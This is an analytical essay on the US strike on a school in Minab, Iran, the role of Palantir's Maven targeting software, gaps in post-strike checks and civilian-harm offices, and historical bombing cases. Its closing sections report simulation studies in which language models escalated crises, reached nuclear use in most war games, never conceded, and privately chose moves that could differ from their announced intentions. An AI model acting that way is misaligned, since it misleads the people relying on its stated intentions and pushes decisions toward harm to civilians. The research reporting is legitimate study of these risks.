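A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate a crackdown on protests, published its report on 17 September 2026. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard is lower than the one a criminal court requires, and the report is not legally binding. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

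The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found that the missiles went where planners had aimed them, but not that the planners knew they were aiming at a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "wilfully", which here means recklessly.

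Recklessness depends on what people knew. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the mission said failing to update the databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective was more than negligence, because the United States was aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object. The warnings CNN described would support this, because a commander who bypasses a notice that the data are badly out of date knows there is a risk.

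The commanders' best defence is probably that the warning applied to many entries, so they could not tell from it that any particular building was a school. But if, say, a tenth of the outdated entries were wrong, a commander who struck 200 of them without checking should have expected to hit about 20 wrong targets, even without knowing which ones. Commanders also had time to check fixed sites, which matters under the legal duty to verify.

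The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. Shalev said the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. After publication, a White House spokesperson dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither statement, as quoted by AP, addressed the outdated data.

### The unreleased Pentagon report

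The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April 2026, according to lawmakers whom Cohen cites. Central Command then kept it. A US official told CNN that it needed more examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Leaders also put off ordering the usual intelligence review of the strike.

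On 19 May, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with a US missile. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Kaine asked Hegseth to answer seven questions by 14 August, including what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican like Hegseth, told AP that Congress had not received enough information.

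In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Minab school report would be withheld until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report does not seem to have come out since. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

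### Two accounts of AI's role

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the same case in more detail on the news site Semafor. In September, a Bloomberg investigation named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings in a partisan newsletter, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes well beyond them.

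| | Semafor, March | Bloomberg, September, as Erfan summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review |
| Where the error came from | People missed changes in satellite images, and missed or did not record public information about the school | Outdated intelligence, and a 2019 finding that never reached the main database |
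| What AI did | Mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, while this site was probably on a list built up over decades | Cut hours of target work to minutes; some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not |
| What else went wrong | Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label | Cuts left one person on Central Command's ten-person civilian harm team |

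Semafor's sources mostly explain how the wrong label got onto the list, while Bloomberg's mostly explain why nobody removed it. There is no good evidence that AI put it there. But software that did not create an error can still make it more likely to go uncorrected, if people check less because they think the software is checking.

The reports conflict over how much Maven had to do with fixed targets. Semafor describes a process run by humans, with computer vision as a backup, but The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming that Maven was involved in this strike, since the site was probably on an older list. Bloomberg's sources seem better placed than Semafor's because they worked on the inquiry and spoke months later. Until the Pentagon publishes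 the report, outsiders can't check either account against the record.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have prevented it. That is plausible for software that searches the internet and compares old images with new ones, but a model given only the target database would have repeated the label.

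Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If some officers relied on Maven to find outdated entries while Palantir considered that someone else's job, nobody was checking for them. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

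The US military made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, during the Kosovo war. Working from outdated maps, the CIA wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some officers in 2026 reportedly assumed that Maven would flag old data. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were spread thin. Checking the embassy's address would have exposed the mistake in Belgrade. The building in Minab had been military but had since changed use, so only evidence of recent use could have exposed that mistake.

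### Which checks could have caught the error

If five steps each missed 10 percent of errors independently, only one error in 100,000 would get past all five. Minab's target entry went through several reviews, legal scrutiny and a commander's approval, but probably none of these checks was independent of the database.

| Check | Would it have caught the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the software before use | Probably not | Software can work as designed and still display an outdated entry |
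| Linking the 2019 note to the database | Yes, if someone acted on it | An analyst had already found the change |
| A firm limit on the age of data | Probably | Someone would have had to confirm the building's current use |
| Comparing old and new images | Yes, if the old image predated the fence | The walls, entrances and sports field were visible |
| Searching maps and websites | Probably | Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings |
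| The no-strike list | Only if it included the school | Staff knew the list was out of date |
| A second AI model using the same database | No | It would have read the same label |
| Vetting by outside agencies | Probably, with recent imagery | It is unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Legal review and approval | Unlikely from the folder alone | The folder described a military site |
| Watching the site on a school day | Yes | Children arrived every morning |

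The checks that would probably have worked all use information other than the label, such as a date, a newer picture, a public listing or a view of the children. Most of them required few resources. The US military already had change-detection software, but Albergotti's account suggests why it may not have helped. Reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any anomaly for a detailed comparison of images. A reviewer who sees only a recent picture of a building labelled as military may notice no anomaly, and so not request the comparison that would have raised doubt.

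The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Hegseth's cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence then stopped its work updating the list. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's findings.

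Someone who already knows the building was a school can find the sports field in seconds, but staff in February had a thousand targets and no hint about which one was wrong. A search would also have produced many false alarms, because military bases often have housing, clinics and shops nearby.

The workload would still have been manageable. At ten minutes each, 21 people could have searched for all 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. For a fixed site that had been on the list for years, staff could have done most of the work long before the war and then needed only a short update.

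The new functions in Maven could do part of this automatically. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This check would be largely independent of the target database. A function that checks only the military's own files might still have found the 2019 note, but only if someone had connected it to the tool that held the note.

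## Checking results after a strike

Reporters and investigators soon exposed the error at Minab because the missiles had killed more than a hundred children. Most errors attract less attention. If software labels an empty warehouse as a rocket depot and a missile destroys it, probably nobody will complain, and the command will count it as another target destroyed. An army can learn how often its targeting is wrong only by going back to check what it hit.

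Checking is hard because the strike destroys much of the evidence. Analysts can't watch a house to see who lives there after it has been destroyed, and the military may record the dead as enemies. The Intercept (2020) cited experts who said looser US targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. In one strike in Somalia, a US task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man and never learned how many people it had killed, according to The Intercept (2023).

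### How unchecked strikes distort the data

Suppose software flags 1,000 buildings as rocket stores, and 900 of them are. An air force bombs them all, and staff record each one as a rocket store destroyed. Anyone who calculates the software's precision from those records will get 100 percent instead of 90. If developers train the next version on the same records, they will teach it that the 100 wrong buildings were rocket stores.

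The effect is worst for the kinds of building that the software often misidentifies. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 buildings were long sheds with metal chimneys, and only ten of those held rockets. Accurate records would show that the software was right about 20 percent of these sheds, but the false records show that it was right about all 50. The next version will therefore flag similar sheds with more confidence.

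No public account seems to establish whether Maven or the Israeli systems learn from strike records in this way. But false records can do harm even without retraining, because officers who see 1,000 apparent successes have a reason to shorten their checks or lower the threshold.

A command can estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of strikes. If it examined 300 of 13,000 strikes and found 15 wrong targets, the error rate for all 13,000 would probably lie between 3 and 8 percent. At two working days per strike for each analyst, 20 analysts would need 30 working days. If they examined only the strikes that journalists had asked about, they would learn little about the rest.

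Larry Lewis, who founded the centre for autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, considers the lack of checks after a strike the biggest risk. He argues in O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis used to advise the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can produce the same errors faster.

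A check after a strike comes too late for the people the strike killed, but it can protect others. Suppose a recurring fault makes one target in 200 wrong, which would mean 65 wrong strikes in a campaign of 13,000 over 38 days. If staff find and fix the fault after a week, about 12 of those strikes will have happened and the other 53 will not. A good check before each strike could have prevented all 65, so Lewis's ranking of the risks is debatable. But an army that never checks the results of its strikes won't know which earlier checks it needs.

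### The three phases of battle damage assessment

Battle damage assessment is a three-phase review of what a strike hit and what effect it had. It is mainly the job of intelligence staff. The last column of the table uses the invented example of the naval barracks again, which the sailors had left years before the strike.

| Phase | What analysts ask | Evidence they can use | What they might find at the old barracks |
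|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical damage | Did the weapon hit, and how badly did it damage the structure? | Weapon video and the first images | The roof has collapsed |
| 2. Functional damage | Can the target still do its job? | More images, signals and other reports | Nobody can sleep there now |
| 3. Target system | How did the damage affect the larger system and the mission? | All the relevant intelligence | The navy's ships sail with full crews, as before |

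The first two phases would both count the strike as a success, because they assume the label "naval barracks" is correct. An alert analyst might notice children's clothes in the rubble, but neither phase requires anyone to look for them. The third phase is more likely to expose a wrong label, since the loss of a real barracks should have affected the navy. According to Cohen, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) typically carries out this phase, and its analysts go through all the satellite imagery and other sources.

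Even careful assessments can be far off. On 23 February 1991, the day before the ground offensive against Iraq, the military command estimated that bombing had put 39 percent of Iraq's tanks out of action. The DIA estimated 16 percent and the CIA 12 percent. Experts who studied the question after the war put the figure at about 48 percent. The command that ran the campaign was closest, so agencies further from an operation don't always assess it more accurately.

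### The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. The DIA assumed it would play its usual role and began a third-phase assessment without an express request from Central Command. DIA analysts concluded that the strikes had not obliterated Iran's nuclear capabilities, as Cohen recounts.

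The first phase could not have settled this question, because a bomb can land exactly on its aim point and wreck the building there while enough material, equipment and expertise survive elsewhere for the programme to continue.

CNN reported the assessment, which angered the White House and Defense Secretary Hegseth. General Jeffrey Kruse, the DIA's director, later lost his post. The sequence suggests a connection, though it is not explicit in Cohen's sources that the assessment was the reason. Even so, analysts who saw their director lose his job after an unwelcome finding would have reason to hesitate before starting another review without being asked.

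### No third phase after the Minab strike

Analysts finished the first two phases of the Minab assessment within a week, and their results indicated that the United States was responsible. The early phases can therefore reveal a mistake, at least when the strike has already drawn international attention. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA to begin the third phase, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

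Anonymous officials gave two explanations. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" and that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the nuclear-site episode. A US official said the Pentagon intended its separate investigation to replace the third phase, because the case needed a body with no connection to any agency involved in the strike.

The official has a point, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data behind the strike and its analysts would have been reviewing their own agency's mistake. But the first source said the two reviews could have run at the same time, and the DIA's review could have served as evidence in the other.

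The official's explanation also doesn't account for why Central Command restricted the findings to a handful of officers. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, and commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used what the investigators learned to avoid similar errors. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for a plan listing the corrections the department would make, according to Stewart and Ali. Central Command did later tighten its targeting procedures, so some of the lessons evidently reached the staff.

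### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

Battle damage assessment concentrates on the enemy, while a different group of staff investigates harm to civilians. The Pentagon expanded the work on civilian harm after August 2022, when it published an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The plan added specialists at the military commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. It also called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

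The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine (seven civilians and two service members) by the end of the year, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Across the whole department, civilian-harm staff fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen, according to Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026). This is a weaker source, but the two cuts are similar in proportion.

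Officials told Turse that the remaining nine may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This could help such a small staff, but the centre still can't assess an incident unless someone has recorded it.

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reviewed the action plan in May 2026. In February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. The Acting Under Secretary for Policy and the Secretary of the Army then each proposed eliminating the centre or greatly reducing it. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully met any of the objectives. Hegseth had announced no decision on the centre by April 2026, but parts of the department had stopped the work anyway.

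The Army stopped funding a database that would have standardised reports of civilian harm across the commands and was on track to open on 1 October 2025. The Intercept (2026) noted that on the day the watchdog's report came out, the top US commander in the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The database would have given staff a place to collect and compare those reports, though it could not have proved any of them.

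Some of the problems predated the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that slow hiring had delayed the plan from the start, and that the plan's steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, about nine months before the deadline. The vice director of the Joint Staff disputed several findings and wanted the report to say that the department still meets its legal requirements. The inspector general concluded that the department may not meet them, because federal law requires it to have a policy on civilian casualties and to follow that policy.

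The military has its own reasons for doing this work. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties. Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and it may be partly restored, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

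### What outside monitors found in Yemen

The Pentagon's count of civilians killed in 2025 shows how much official checking can depend on outsiders. The department acknowledged 153 deaths, excluding those from its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). In Yemen it accepted 80 deaths at a port, 68 at a detention centre and five in a strike on a home, which add up to 153. The monitoring group Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military, according to its article *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

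The entire official count for the year came from cases that an outside group had brought to the military's attention. The military might have found some of them itself, but the count doesn't show that it would have. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents in the Yemen campaign alone.

Airwars and the Pentagon report similar death tolls where their figures can be compared. Airwars counted at least 84 dead at the port and three or four at the home, while the Pentagon accepted 80 and five. This is some reason to take Airwars's other counts seriously, though the evidence may be weaker for the incidents the military did not accept.

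### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after a military introduced AI targeting. It looked at Somalia, where Maven's computer vision reached a base used by US special forces in December 2017. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

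| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike, at minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

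The rise in harm per strike from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weak evidence that the risk increased. With so few strikes, a gap like this would appear by chance about one time in four if the risk had not changed.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The White House would not confirm this, according to The Intercept. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both. The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven, so the period before Maven includes strikes under two sets of rules.

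US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, gave another explanation for the rise in strikes, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 by its count. It said Somali forces had become more capable and gathered information that led to more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). But the additional information was not necessarily good. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official said there was not enough intelligence to justify air strikes.

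It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. The special operators there disconnected the first algorithms, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Bot Mutiny quotes The Intercept's version of the study as acknowledging that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases.

The two minimum casualty figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The page counts only declared or likely US strikes that US forces had confirmed or for which the reporting was fair or better. The study may therefore include weaker reports, or Airwars may have revised its data.

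The study can't show that Maven caused the extra deaths. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but only the military has the records for that. The numbers are still evidence against the optimistic claim that introducing AI would by itself reduce total civilian deaths, because any benefit from the software was too small to offset everything else that changed.

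### The strike at Barisha

Maven did play a part in an attack in October 2019 near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home from their work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound.

Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. Katrina Manson's book on the project revealed Maven's role only in 2026. Shabibi relies on the book for that role and on interviews with NPR for Barakat's account.

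Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a test of its accuracy would score this case as a success. But the commander could not learn from the detection who was inside or where they were going, and during a raid on a terrorist leader, an unexplained vehicle nearby would have looked like a threat. A system that finds more objects gives a commander more of these decisions to make in seconds.

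The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. If the official files still list the men as enemies, anyone who uses those files to judge Maven will count Barisha as two successes, one for finding the vehicle and one for the strike.

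### Evidence that AI helped avoid harm

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, as Bot Mutiny reports. The company gave no figures in the statement and has an obvious interest in being believed. The Israeli military's statement that its tools have reduced collateral damage has the same weaknesses.

In the replayed drone video, Maven spotted a shepherd much faster than the analyst had. This is better evidence because it shows a way AI could save someone, but nobody has published how often such detections have stopped a real strike. The USS Vincennes incident, in which the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner, supports the general idea, but it too is a single case, and it happened long before modern AI.

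No military seems to have published a comparison of civilian deaths with and without AI under similar conditions, so the case that AI has reduced harm is plausible but weak. The opposite case is not much stronger, because the secrecy that keeps Palantir's claim untested also prevents critics from showing that AI made strikes deadlier.

The military could test the claim by running current software on the original imagery and intelligence from several hundred old strikes, including some known to have killed civilians. Staff would count how many of the harmful strikes the software flagged and how many sound strikes it would have stopped. They would need the kind of standardised records that the Army stopped paying for.

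Software built for the purpose would probably do better in such a test than software built to find targets. O'Connor quotes Lewis as saying that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

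## Political and strategic context in AI-supported decisions

A strike can hit a correctly identified military target, harm no civilians and still leave the attacker worse off. Suppose the sailors in the invented port town had never left the barracks. The building is correctly labeled as a barracks, only sailors live there, and a bomb destroys it at night. But the navy's commander had been about to back a ceasefire that the army opposed, and after the attack he changes his mind.

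Strategic context means the political aims, adversary intentions, allies, negotiations and escalation risks that make a strike useful or harmful. An analyst can often find a factual error by examining the target more closely, but more images of a barracks would not show how destroying it would affect a ceasefire. US doctrine calls for assessing whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, but a targeting staff can do this only if it knows about events that the target folder doesn't cover.

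### The Al-Firdos bunker

Before dawn on 13 February 1991, four weeks into the air war against Iraq, two American F-117 stealth aircraft each dropped a 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb on the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad. Both bombs hit, and the surrounding neighbourhood was untouched. The bombs killed about 400 civilians sheltering inside, according to the US Army monograph *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (West, 2020).

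US officials said the bunker was a command post. They cited its camouflaged roof, armed guards and protected communications equipment, and said electronic monitoring had shown rising activity for two weeks. Iraq said it was an air-raid shelter, and many reporters at the scene saw no sign of military equipment. An engineer from the Swedish company that built it said such bunkers had a civilian shelter on the top floor and a communications centre underneath, which would make both descriptions partly right. West considers the bunker a lawful target given the intelligence available, but faults the planners for not scrutinizing it more closely even though it stood in a residential area.

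The case therefore involves a factual error, because the planners did not know that civilians slept there. West doubts that destroying a command post would have justified knowingly killing 400 people.

The strike also had political consequences that the planners had not weighed. Arkin (1997) reports in *Baghdad. The Urban Sanctuary in Desert Storm?* that Washington began to insist on approving every target in the city. His records show that stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad on 18 of the 28 days up to and including the strike, but on only six of the war's remaining 15 days. Bad weather may explain part of the drop, and some limits predated the strike. More than a week earlier, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had decided that attacks on Baghdad's bridges were not worth the risk.

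The effect of the restrictions is harder to judge. Arkin inspected nearly every target in the city after the war and concluded that bombing Baghdad had achieved little of military value anyway. The Al-Firdos bombing is good evidence that one accurate strike can put other targets off limits to an air force, but public support in the West held, and the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait two weeks later.

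A clearer example of a pointless strike on a correctly identified target came on the last night of the war, when stealth aircraft dropped 21 bombs on the headquarters of Iraq's ruling Ba'ath party. The records list no misses that night, but the building was empty.

### A military failure that served its purpose

The same war also produced the opposite result. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, and the coalition feared that Israeli retaliation would split the alliance. Coalition aircraft flew 2,767 sorties, or individual flights, against the missiles and their support sites, about 15 percent of the strategic air campaign. By early February they had flown more than half of those sorties without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. A launcher could be five miles from its firing site in ten minutes, and some decoys were indistinguishable from the real thing at more than 25 yards.

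Davis (2002), in *On Target*, a US Air Force history, calls the Scud hunt an almost complete military failure. He also concludes that it was worth the effort, because it kept the rate of firing at a level Israel could tolerate, and Israel stayed out of the war. We can't know whether Israel would have stayed out anyway. Still, software that ranked missions by launchers destroyed per flight would have ranked the Scud hunt last, and a commander who followed that ranking might have lost the alliance.

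### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use economics to argue that better AI will make human judgement more important in war. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

**AI makes predictions.** Prediction here means filling in missing information from the data available. Labelling a blurred shape as a launcher is a prediction, and so is estimating where the launcher will go next.

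This argument dates from 2020, before today's chatbots. Language models can now summarise an adversary's speeches, recall how earlier crises ended and draft courses of action. A model might well infer from the local press that the navy's commander favours a ceasefire, and alert a planner. These abilities are useful, and they weaken any claim that software can handle only objects and coordinates. But the model's output is still an inference about the world, and it does not settle how much the ceasefire is worth.

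**A decision also needs judgement.** Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" to mean deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. If a command considers a wrong strike 19 times as bad as a missed target, it needs to be at least 95 percent sure that a target is valid before striking. A bunker that is 97 percent likely to be a valid target meets that threshold. If peace talks then open and the government decides that a wrong strike would now be 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 percent and the bunker no longer qualifies, even though the prediction is still 97 percent.

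Software could perhaps predict the judgement too, by learning from a commander's past approvals. That might work for routine targets, but it would fail on the day the talks opened, because the past approvals reflect the old priorities. A language model given information about the talks might produce more cautious recommendations, but its estimate of what the government wants does not commit the government to anything.

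As AI makes predictions easier to produce, the need for judgement grows, because someone has to decide what to do about each additional prediction.

When software proposes more targets, human judgement becomes more valuable in the economic sense because demand for it rises, but the supply does not necessarily rise too. If the software proposes ten times as many targets and the commander's hours stay the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention it did before.

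**People can settle only some judgements in advance.** The no-strike list does this for hospitals, since one decision applies to thousands of buildings. It works like a standard treatment that follows directly from a diagnosis, so that a machine that makes the diagnosis could almost prescribe. Other conditions, such as diabetes and depression, need a doctor who considers the particular patient. For complicated military cases, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect judgement to spread down the ranks, so that even junior personnel will have to make sense of the politics around them.

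After the politically damaging Al-Firdos strike, Washington took targeting decisions away from the people closest to the targets. Leaders may do the same with AI-supported targeting, and they would then become the bottleneck.

**War usually offers poor data and contested aims.** Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon fires on the wrong target |
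| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Modern armies have a great deal of data, but most of the sources that feed a targeting system describe objects and movements. A developer can collect a million pictures of vehicles, while only a few past cases resemble a particular ceasefire, and the outcome of each had several causes.

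An adversary can also make good data less useful. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when AI solves one problem, a capable enemy will respond by changing the problem. Iraq did this without facing AI. Ministers and key staff left their buildings with files and equipment before the bombing began. Arkin found no firm evidence that any leadership target in Baghdad was in use when the bombs hit it. Iraq's government then took foreign reporters to Al-Firdos and let them report without censorship, which put pressure on the judgement of leaders in Washington.

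### Human commanders without context

People often lack the same context that machines lack. When Powell reviewed the campaign after Al-Firdos, he asked his staff about the value of "making the rubble bounce", but there was little rubble in Baghdad. Over the whole war, 244 laser-guided bombs and 86 cruise missiles landed on targets there, about 3 percent of the guided weapons the coalition used, and on 18 days the coalition didn't strike the city at all.

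Powell's picture of the bombing was wrong, but his decision may have been right, given how little Arkin thinks the strikes achieved. Software that showed him an accurate count would have corrected the picture, but he would still have had to decide whether the remaining targets were worth the political risk.

People also forecast badly. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, cites research by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who found that human predictions are often overconfident, rest on the wrong mental models and seldom change enough when new information arrives. A fair evaluation of AI therefore compares it with the officers who would otherwise do the work, given the time and information they actually have.

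In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that good data and clear judgement may both be missing in war. Their argument that armies will need both is persuasive, but it does not show that armies will have them, or that the people who exercise judgement will judge well.

### Three reasons context goes missing

Political and strategic context can be missing because the data do not contain it, because staff ask the system only for targets, or because nobody has settled the political aim. The bombing of Baghdad is an example of all three.

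| Why context is missing | What happened in 1991 |
|---|---|
| The data do not contain it | Planners expected precise strikes to show the Iraqi people that the regime was vulnerable. Iraqi officials said after the war that the precision had been reassuring |
| Staff ask only for targets | US intelligence knew that Saddam Hussein often used couriers and face-to-face meetings, but planners looking for communications targets listed telephone exchanges and bridges |
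| Nobody has settled the aim | Washington disowned any attempt to kill Saddam, while the Air Force flew 260 missions against places where he might have been |

More computing power does little when the data are missing. A language model can list open questions, such as how the enemy's leaders interpret a bombing campaign, and an intelligence service can then try to answer them. Even with a well-placed source, the answer may come too late to inform the decision.

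AI could help most where staff have asked too narrow a question. A headquarters that already uses a language model could have it search for information about the political consequences of each proposed strike, such as who uses the site, who is negotiating with whom and which allies might object. The search would take minutes and might find the navy commander's support for a ceasefire. An officer would have to check the sources, as with any other summary.

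Software cannot decide a government's aim. A model might usefully detect that two official documents give different reasons for the war, but someone with authority has to choose between them. Until they do, a system that ranks targets will use whatever measure of importance its designers or users put in.

Wood and colleagues add that how a support system frames a choice can undermine judgement. A screen that lists three weapons for one target encourages the user to compare weapons, and it may not show the option of leaving the target alone.

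### Early crisis simulations

Researchers have tested how language models make political decisions, mostly by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and human national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario's framing had a large effect on the models' choices. The models also responded too little to differences between opponents.

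These results are mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models tested. The comparison with experts is still valuable, because without one it is hard to tell whether a scenario would push anyone towards war.

### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test in which three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

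On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only verbal descriptions of them, not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action changed was informed.

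Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline. The table's win totals exclude self-play games, but its last column includes both sides of each one, so each model has 14 appearances.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Appearances at or above the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |
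| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 |

At least one side reached that level in 95 percent of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count seems to include every action ranked above it, including a threat of strategic attack, so the share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may be lower.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

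The models never made a concession in roughly 650 choices, even when losing badly, although eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up. The most accommodating action they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Choices within a game depend on each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 650. The 21 games had 42 player positions, and by the rule of three, finding no concessions in any of them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent of positions.

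### How a deadline changed behaviour

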